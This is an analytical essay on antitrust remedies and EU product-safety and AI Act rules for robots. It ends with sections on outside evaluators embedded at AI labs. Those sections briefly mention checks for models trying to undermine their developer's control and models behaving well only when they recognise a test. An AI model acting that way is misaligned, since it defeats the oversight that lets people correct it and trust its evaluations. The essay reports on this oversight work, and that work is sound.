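The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and possibly Android later. Judge Mehta refused, because Google "did not use [them] to effect any illegal restraints". According to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*, he required proof of a significant causal connection between Chrome and the monopoly, and proof that milder remedies would fail, and he found neither. The requirement comes from the Microsoft appeal, which has made it hard to break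 up a company over the terms of its contracts.

Generative AI strongly influenced the remedies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). After the trial on Google's conduct, chatbots such as ChatGPT became serious competitors to search engines. Judge Mehta therefore extended the remedies to chatbots, so that Google could not use its power in search to dominate that market as well.

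Under the judgment, Google may still pay to be the default, but each such contract, including those for the Gemini app, can last at most a year. Google cannot make payments or an app store licence conditional on a phone maker avoiding competing AI products. It also cannot make its payment for placing search on one device depend on what the maker does with its other devices, which prevents the kind of all-or-nothing payment seen in the European Android case.

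These limits probably don't extend to robots. The government wanted the judgment to cover any product that uses generative AI, but Judge Mehta thought this would include products unrelated to search, so he included only those for which answering a wide range of questions is a principal function. Gemini Robotics controls robots, so Google could probably still bar a robot maker from using other companies' models, unless another law prevented it.

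Google must also share parts of its search index and some data on what users search for and click on. Competitors can buy Google's search results for a limited share of their own users' queries, 40 percent in the first year. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no national security risk and show a plan to compete. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee.

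Google wanted companies to prove every year that they still qualified. The government called this red tape and preferred audits when it had grounds for suspicion. Judge Mehta agreed with Google, because an audit might come only after someone had misused the data. A similar arrangement could work for robot models. A supplier could make access conditional on safety requirements, and a public authority would decide whether a competitor met them.

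### Setting up the committee

The limits on contracts took effect on 3 February 2026, but the rest of the remedy has been slow. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes the committee's first months. The court appointed the first three members in January, and they spent two months negotiating their contracts, confidentiality and legal protection before starting work on 30 March. By May they were still choosing two more members, hiring staff and waiting for Google to name an employee who could answer questions about data security. The government expected competitors to receive data in late 2026 or early 2027 at the earliest.

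The parties also argued about how much of the committee's evidence Google could see. The committee needs confidential information from Google's competitors, and Google wants to check the evidence behind recommendations that affect it. Google asked for everything the committee considered. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), Judge Mehta mostly limited Google's access to material the committee relied on, since competitors might otherwise share less. A robot maker that complained about a model supplier it still depended on would face the same risk of disclosure.

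Google pays for the committee, so the committee's independence needs other protection. Members may not work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards. In August, the parties were still working out how this rule applied to staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Their proposed list of competitors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division. Such a rule protects against bias but makes it harder to recruit AI experts, because it leaves them few large employers to return to.

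Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, doubts that the contract limits will achieve much, because Google can outbid everyone for the default position each year. Soon after the judgment, Apple agreed to use Gemini in its voice assistant, Siri. Sharma expects more from data sharing if the data are recent and priced close to Google's costs. A competitor of Google helped fund the research, but Judge Mehta also accepted that no one was likely to outbid Google.

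Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to reverse the verdict, while the government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A ruling is therefore unlikely before 2027, and it could cancel the remedies before competitors have had much use of the data.

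Critics think the courts have become too cautious. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, notes that in September 2026 a second judge found a break-up of Google unnecessary, this time in advertising technology. But Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, considers Judge Mehta's refusal correct. Either way, a robot maker can expect an American court not to break it up unless owning both layers is itself the violation.

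### When a company must supply a rival

Google and Microsoft had to share information because they had already broken the law in other ways. It is much harder to win a case against a company that has only refused to supply a rival, and two Supreme Court decisions set the limits for such cases.

In the 1985 *Aspen Skiing* case, one company owned three of the four mountains at a Colorado ski resort and a smaller rival owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket. The larger company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its own lift tickets to the rival, even at the full retail price. The rival's share of skiers fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up profitable sales without a convincing business reason.

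*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) involved Verizon, a successor to one of AT&T's local companies. The 1996 telecommunications law required Verizon to let competitors use its network, and it had processed their orders badly. A customer of AT&T, one of those competitors, claimed that this poor service also violated antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed because Verizon had never chosen to sell this access and the FCC already supervised it. The Court described *Aspen* as close to the outer limit of the law and warned judges against imposing a duty to deal that they cannot "adequately and reasonably supervise".

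Jing, who worked on AI partnerships at the FTC, applies these decisions to Nvidia, which has invested in some of its customers. If Nvidia refused to sell chips to those customers' competitors, a court would ask whether it had given up profitable sales and whether harm to competition was the only explanation. Jing notes that no public evidence shows Nvidia has done this.

The test can miss the most profitable kind of foreclosure. In the earlier example, a merged firm gained a net $1.5 million by cutting off a rival robot maker, so it could tell a court that it had sacrificed nothing. An appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013). Microsoft had withdrawn a Windows feature that a competing word processor needed, and the judges considered the whole company's profits instead of the profits from Windows alone.

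| Company | What it supplies to other robot makers | Likely position if it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Neither its robot model nor its chip | Almost certainly lawful, since it has never sold them |
| Nvidia | On-board computers, to most of the industry | Open to challenge if it stopped selling to one maker at a loss |
| Google | Robot models, to selected partners | Stronger claim for a partner it dropped than for an applicant it never accepted |
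| OpenAI | General models, to almost anyone | Depends on market power, and it could cite its usage policies |

The law therefore discourages companies from ever sharing, because a robot maker that opens its model to rivals and later withdraws it takes a greater legal risk than one that never shared it. The rule also has a sound purpose, since a company that must share whatever it develops has less reason to develop it. Courts are poor at setting prices, too. Any general duty for integrated robot makers to supply their rivals would have to come from Congress.

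### Speed, information and independent checks

| Remedy | Time to take effect | What the authority had to know | Cost to joint design | New independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone registration | 9 years after *Carterfone* | Safe electrical limits at the socket | Low | Tests against a public standard |
| AT&T's break-up | 9 years after the lawsuit | Where to divide the company, then which exceptions to grant | High | Seven independent buyers of equipment |
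| Microsoft's disclosure | 4 years to the settlement, several more for usable documents | How Windows works in detail | Low | A committee, until 2011 |
| Google's contract limits | 5 years | What the contracts contain | Almost none | None |
| Google's data sharing | 6 years or more | Privacy, prices and the value of the data | Low | A committee, for 6 years |

These remedies were all too slow for an industry like robotics. Nine years ago Google had just sold Boston Dynamics, and neither Figure nor the Optimus project existed. Contract rules take effect soonest after a ruling because a company only has to stop enforcing a clause, but they help only if rivals are good enough to win customers once the clause is gone.

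A court needs a lot of information to break up a company but less afterwards, since the separated company has no reason to favour its former owner. AT&T's settlement lost part of this advantage because it also restricted what the regional companies could do. A court can order disclosure without knowing much about the technology, but it then needs engineers for years to check whether the company has complied.

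Of the three remedies, the Bell break-up harmed joint design most, because it put a legal boundary between the local network and the services that ran over it. The other two let Microsoft and Google keep designing their products as a whole. Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, observes that Judge Mehta avoided ordering Google to redesign anything. If makers are right that a robot's model and body work best when developed together, an order to separate them would do more harm than dividing the telephone network did.

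Only the two telephone remedies created checkpoints that could stop a product. Under registration, a device that failed the tests could not use the network. The regional companies could refuse Western Electric's equipment, and they did buy much more from other suppliers. The regional companies met all three conditions because they could also rely on engineers who understood the equipment, and they would have lost customers if a switch was bad.

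The two technical committees had excellent information but could not hold back a product. They looked for obstacles to competition rather than dangers to users. A similar committee at a robot maker could read the company's software and fleet records and might well discover a hazard. Unless the court's order also told it to look for safety problems, it would have no clear authority to act on that hazard.

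### Does AT&T's safety argument work for robots?

AT&T justified its monopoly partly by predicting that other manufacturers' equipment would damage the network. The prediction was reasonable, since such damage was possible in theory, but AT&T had overstated the risk and was largely wrong. After 1977, people connected millions of devices from other manufacturers, and the network kept working.

Companies still use this argument. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google appealed against European orders to open Android further, saying they would "weaken vital security protections". Google may be right about particular protections. The Carterfone decision suggests asking which protections would weaken, and whether a published requirement could preserve them without letting Google decide who gets access.

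A public standard with independent testing would work well for some parts of a robot. An engineer can measure how hard an arm pushes, how fast it moves and how soon it stops after someone presses the emergency button. A battery, a gripper or an independent safety sensor has a limited number of connections, like a telephone. A robot maker that refused all outside grippers on safety grounds would be in AT&T's position, and such a standard would be the obvious answer.

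Unlike a telephone's, an AI model's safety depends on the body it controls. A telephone that stays within the electrical limits is safe on any line, so 20 types of telephone need 20 tests. A robot model that moves safely in a light humanoid could injure someone in a heavy one, so ten models and 20 bodies could need 200 tests. The maker's claim that it must control the whole system is therefore much stronger than AT&T's was.

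A telephone's voltage is also much easier to test than a robot's behaviour. If a robot makes n movements and none is dangerous, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous movements is below 3/n. To show that fewer than one movement in 100,000 is dangerous, they would need 300,000 movements without a dangerous one. At one movement a minute, that would take a single robot about 208 days and a fleet of 100 just over two days. So a large integrated maker can test its model far more easily than a small competitor or an independent laboratory, unless the maker has to lend them robots or share its records.

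Robots also differ from telephones in whom they can harm. The registration rules protected telephone workers and other customers, and left owners to judge the quality of their own telephones. A humanoid is most dangerous to the person standing next to it, who may not have chosen it. The case for testing before sale is therefore stronger for robots than it was for telephones, whether one company makes the whole machine or several do.

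A telephone also stayed the same after it passed its test, whereas a robot's maker can update the robot's software overnight. A registration system for robots would therefore have to record the software version and specify which changes require a new test.

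## European product rules and evaluators inside AI companies

Product safety rules apply to every company before it sells anything, whereas a court can order remedies only after a company has broken the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will govern most robots in the EU from 20 January 2027. It requires a conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets legal safety requirements before it is sold. An outside test body must take part in the assessment of some machines, and the maker can assess the rest itself.

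Suppose two companies want to sell similar warehouse humanoids in the EU. The integrated maker designs the body, the on-board computer and the AI model itself. The assembler buys the body and the model from separate suppliers and sells the finished robot under its own name. Fewer outsiders examine the integrated maker's work, but it doesn't face stricter rules to compensate, because the requirements in European law depend mostly on what the robot does rather than on who made its parts.

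### When an outside test body has to approve the robot

The company that markets a machine under its own name is legally its manufacturer, so the integrated maker and the assembler start with the same duties. Each has to assess the risks, compile a technical file, sign a declaration that the robot meets the requirements and attach the CE mark. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so Tesla would have to assess Optimus before putting it to work in its factory near Berlin.

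The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessment, including lifts for servicing vehicles and cartridge-powered fixing tools. Humanoids are not on the list, but two categories cover safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. These functions can be in a separately sold component or in "embedded systems" within a machine (quoted in Baker McKenzie, 2025).

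A safety function reduces a risk, so its failure could increase that risk. The model that moves the arms usually doesn't perform one. If both humanoids stop when a conventional laser scanner detects something within a metre, both companies can certify their own robots, even though a neural network decides every movement. But if a neural network has to recognise people and slow the robot down, it performs a safety function, and an outside body may have to assess it.

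Integration makes little difference here, because a company cannot avoid the test body by making the component itself. The integrated maker has to submit its built-in system, while the assembler can either do the same or buy a separate safety component that already has a certificate.

The bigger uncertainty is what "self-evolving" means. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the term covers most machine-learning components, including networks that stop learning before sale, because training has already made their behaviour hard to predict. But the regulation's text on risk assessment, which IBF Solutions quotes, refers to hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life. That suggests the term means systems that keep changing after sale.

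On the narrower reading, a humanoid that recognises people with a fixed network would need no outside assessment, even if its maker collected recordings from the fleet, retrained the network at headquarters and sent the updated version to the robots. The broader reading serves the purpose of the rule better, since a fixed network can also fail to detect a crouching person, but the narrower one seems closer to the wording.

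Where the law requires a test body, that body must refuse a certificate if the robot fails the requirements, and it can later suspend or withdraw certain approvals. It is not allowed to design, supply, buy or use the machines it assesses, or to advise their makers. Nvidia's inspection laboratory, which prepares customers for certification, could therefore hardly issue the certificate as well. The maker still chooses the test body and pays its fee. But a body that refuses a certificate has to inform its supervising authority and the other bodies that assess similar machines, which makes it harder for the maker to shop around for a lenient one.

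A maker can also choose "full quality assurance", in which the test body approves and monitors the company's quality system while the company's own engineers check the designs. This option probably suits a large integrated maker best, and it leaves more of the judgement to the company.

### What the robot standards cover

Makers can self-certify some moderately risky machines only if the machines follow European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. That condition doesn't apply to unlisted machines, such as a humanoid with a conventional safety scanner, so the maker can certify such a humanoid even though no complete standard for it exists.

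ISO, the international standards organisation, revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. It covers robot arms and the workplaces around them, including how hard an arm may press against a person. An ordinary robot arm can safely stop and lose power in an emergency, but a two-legged humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. An older standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

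Guidance on AI is also incomplete. According to IBF Solutions, a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers the risks of using AI in safety functions and methods for controlling them. As a technical report, it offers engineers advice but sets no pass-or-fail limits for robots. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that until suitable standards exist, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should also consider the state of scientific knowledge to avoid liability.

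The European Commission could require outside testing for all humanoids without a new law by adding them to the list of machines that need it. It can add a category if the machines present a serious risk and either standards are missing or the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. Humanoids arguably meet those conditions already. The European Parliament and the member states would normally have two months to object.

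### How the AI Act now treats robots

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which can include AI that keeps a machine from hurting people. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 exempted machinery from most of these duties. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the act's list of product laws. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead.

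This spares manufacturers a second assessment of the same safety system. But EUROGIP notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Companies can sell robots under the Machinery Regulation for more than 18 months after January 2027 before those additional requirements are due. In the meantime, they may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

The AI Act's high-risk duties also start later than planned. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists a 16-month delay, to 2 December 2027, for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products.

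The move to Section B matters most to the assembler. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. An assembler needs this agreement because it has to certify a robot whose model it may be unable to examine. But only a few of the act's articles apply to products in Section B, and they include neither Article 25 nor the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. The Commission might restore similar duties, but its task is to carry over technical requirements, and an agreement between two companies may not count as one. An assembler can still ask for these terms in its contract. A large assembler might get them from Google or OpenAI, but a small one might have to accept whatever terms they offer.

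Home robots may come under different rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that European law on electrical or radio equipment already covers. A robot vacuum fits that description, and the maker of a home humanoid with a wireless connection might argue that its product does too. Radio equipment law remains in Section A, so Article 25 could apply to a humanoid in a kitchen but not to the same machine in a warehouse. This could change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission can now limit AI Act duties that overlap with other product laws.

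Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025 and remain in force after the amendment. They must keep a technical file for the Commission's AI Office, give companies that build the model into products enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of their training data. Most open models are exempt from the first two duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

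GPT-6 Astra is clearly a general-purpose model, but a robot model may not be. The criteria in the Commission's guidelines are that a general-purpose model took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A model that produces only joint movements would not meet the second criterion, however large it was. The assembler might therefore have a legal right to documents if it buys a general-purpose model, but not if it buys one made specifically to move robots.

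### What disappears when one firm makes everything

A robot body bought from a supplier comes with more paperwork than an AI model does. If the body lacks only the software for a use its supplier has foreseen, the Machinery Regulation treats it as a complete machine, and the supplier has to carry out its own conformity assessment. If the body cannot perform any specific task by itself, it counts as "partly completed machinery". The supplier then writes a technical file, provides assembly instructions and signs a declaration of incorporation, which states that the body meets the relevant requirements.

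The model's supplier probably has no duties under the Machinery Regulation. Software can be a safety component, but not if the machine needs it in order to work and no ordinary component could replace it. A robot can't move without its model, so the model isn't a safety component, even though a bad one could make the robot dangerous.

The table assumes that the assembler's body is partly completed machinery and that both robots use a self-evolving safety system.

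| Document or outside party | Assembler | Integrated maker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file and declaration for the finished robot | Yes | Yes |
| Separate file, declaration and instructions for the body | From the body supplier | None |
| Duty to name the body's supplier to the authorities for ten years | Yes | None |
| Information from a general-purpose model's developer | Yes, with exceptions for open models | No separate recipient |
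| File on a general-purpose model for the AI Office | Kept by the model developer | Kept by the maker |
| Outside assessment of the safety system | Yes | Yes |
| National authority that can order a recall | Yes | Yes |

When a robot maker builds its own bodies, the most valuable safeguard lost is the body supplier's duty to warn. A supplier that has reason to believe its product breaks the safety requirements and presents a risk must tell the authorities immediately, even if that embarrasses the assembler. An engineer who finds the same fault in an integrated maker's gearbox department reports it to a manager. The company must then inform the authorities, but if it doesn't, no other company has a duty to report the fault.

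Independent importers and shops have a similar duty. They must not sell a robot if they have reason to think it fails the requirements, and must report any risk. An integrated maker that sells directly to customers removes this check as well, though an assembler could also sell directly.

### Updates that change a robot after sale

The European Union treats anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, whether physical or digital, as its new manufacturer, who must assess it again. A modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk serious enough to require new protective measures. Software updates that the original manufacturer planned therefore do not trigger this duty, while other companies' updates can.

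A software company might offer a better model for the integrated maker's humanoid that moves the arms so fast that the robot needs an extra guard. If the maker never planned for outside models, this change could count as a substantial modification and make the software company the robot's legal manufacturer. If the maker had planned from the start to release faster versions of its own model, the same change would not count as one. The maker would still have to keep the robot within the safety requirements and consult the test body about changes that might affect a certified design. But the rule makes it riskier to supply a new model for another company's robot than to update one's own.

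The regulation also requires manufacturers to enable a log of safety software uploaded to a machine after sale, and to keep it enabled for five years after each upload. An authority investigating injuries at six companies could therefore check whether the robots had received the same safety update. However, the log might not show changes to the movement model, because that model doesn't necessarily perform a safety function.

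### Recalls and compensation

National market surveillance authorities check machines that are already on sale. If an authority finds that a humanoid breaks the rules, it can require the manufacturer to fix the problem. If the manufacturer doesn't, the authority must ensure that the robot is recalled or withdrawn, or that its sale is restricted. Other EU countries must then act too, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. The authorities can also act against a robot that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous. OSHA has no such power over manufacturers.

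This gives the authority strong leverage, since a manufacturer could lose the whole EU market, but the authority first needs a reason to investigate. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the American order that requires carmakers to report every serious crash that happens with driver assistance on. Manufacturers have to report a risk when they have reason to believe that their machine fails the requirements, so they are the first to judge whether it does.

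An authority can also demand a machine's source code if it needs the code to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something a human can read, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that no inspector can read as instructions. An inspector may therefore learn little from the code about why a robot hit someone, and would usually learn more from tests and recordings.

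A new Product Liability Directive also changes the compensation rules for products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI models, as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by their updates or by the lack of a safety update. If the technology is so complex that an injured person would struggle to prove a defect, a court can presume one.

Someone injured by the assembler's humanoid could claim from the assembler and from the supplier of a defective body or model. Each liable company can owe the full amount, so the injured person doesn't have to work out who should pay which share. At least for compensation, this weakens the argument that one responsible firm is easier to deal with. In the EU, a contract like OpenAI's services agreement can decide which company ultimately pays, but it can't stop an injured person from suing the developer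 of a defective model.

Liability gives a separate model supplier its own reason to look for faults, so more companies have a reason to look when a robot is assembled from different firms' products. But each company's reason can be weaker than an integrated maker's, because each may pay only part of the compensation. Suppose a €400,000 test would prevent an accident that leads to €900,000 in compensation. An integrated maker would save money by doing the test. If an assembler and its two suppliers each expect to pay a third of the compensation, or €300,000, none of them would save money by paying for the test alone. They could share its cost, but only if they knew about the risk and trusted one another.

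### Evaluators by invitation

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with exceptions. In late 2026, two of the three went further and let outside evaluators work inside the company. These checks depend on contracts, so they might replace some of what a company loses when it has no independent suppliers.

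METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a team of six at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this "employee-like" access as a way to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

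METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. This matters because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November 2026 assessment of how quickly Anthropic is speeding up its own research. Readers could learn METR's conclusion but not fully check it.

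OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which examines a particular part of OpenAI's work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.

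Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Over six weeks, its staff can examine a handful of models, their raw written reasoning, and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get any further access. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

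Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restriction on conversations is serious because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down.

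The evaluators also vary in independence. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it resembles contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. European law would bar a manufacturer from owning the test body that assesses its machines.

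### The right to publish and the power to refuse

The table compares three of these arrangements with a notified body, the official term for a test body that a European government has authorised.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Notified body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models and selected tests | What the assessment requires |
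| Publication | Its own reports | Two reports | One report, on released models only | Professional secrecy, except towards authorities |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No public report to redact |
| Stopping a release | No | No | No | Can refuse a certificate the maker needs |

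The evaluators can tell the public about a danger but, like the technical committees in the Microsoft and Google cases, cannot stop a release. Unlike those committees, they were not appointed by a court. A notified body can keep a robot off the market, though it normally can't tell the public why.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those examiners. However, Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and understates the effect of publication. A company that has promised not to veto a report would damage its reputation by ending the arrangement just before an unfavorable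 report.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies sought significant control over the right to publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI has said can delay a release. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review, and nothing obliges it to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

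### Neither programme covers robots

None of the published terms mentions robots. According to Mowshowitz's quotations from the announcement, OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use. METR's work at Anthropic, which does not make robots, covers its models and safety practices.

Evaluations of a general model could still matter to a robot maker. If an evaluator found that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the maker would have reason to distrust its own tests of that model in a robot. But an evaluator who reads a model's reasoning won't discover that a gripper closes too hard or that a humanoid falls when it loses power. Those faults depend on the robot's body, and finding them takes engineers with access to the machine.

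Under its present terms, Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI first tried its planned humanoid in its own American buildings with an unreleased model, Transluce could not report publicly on that model, and no European test body would have to examine the robot. If OpenAI put the same robot to regular work in a European data centre, it would count as a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation, even without a customer. It would have to assess the robot before use, and might need an outside body for the assessment if a self-evolving AI system performed a safety function.
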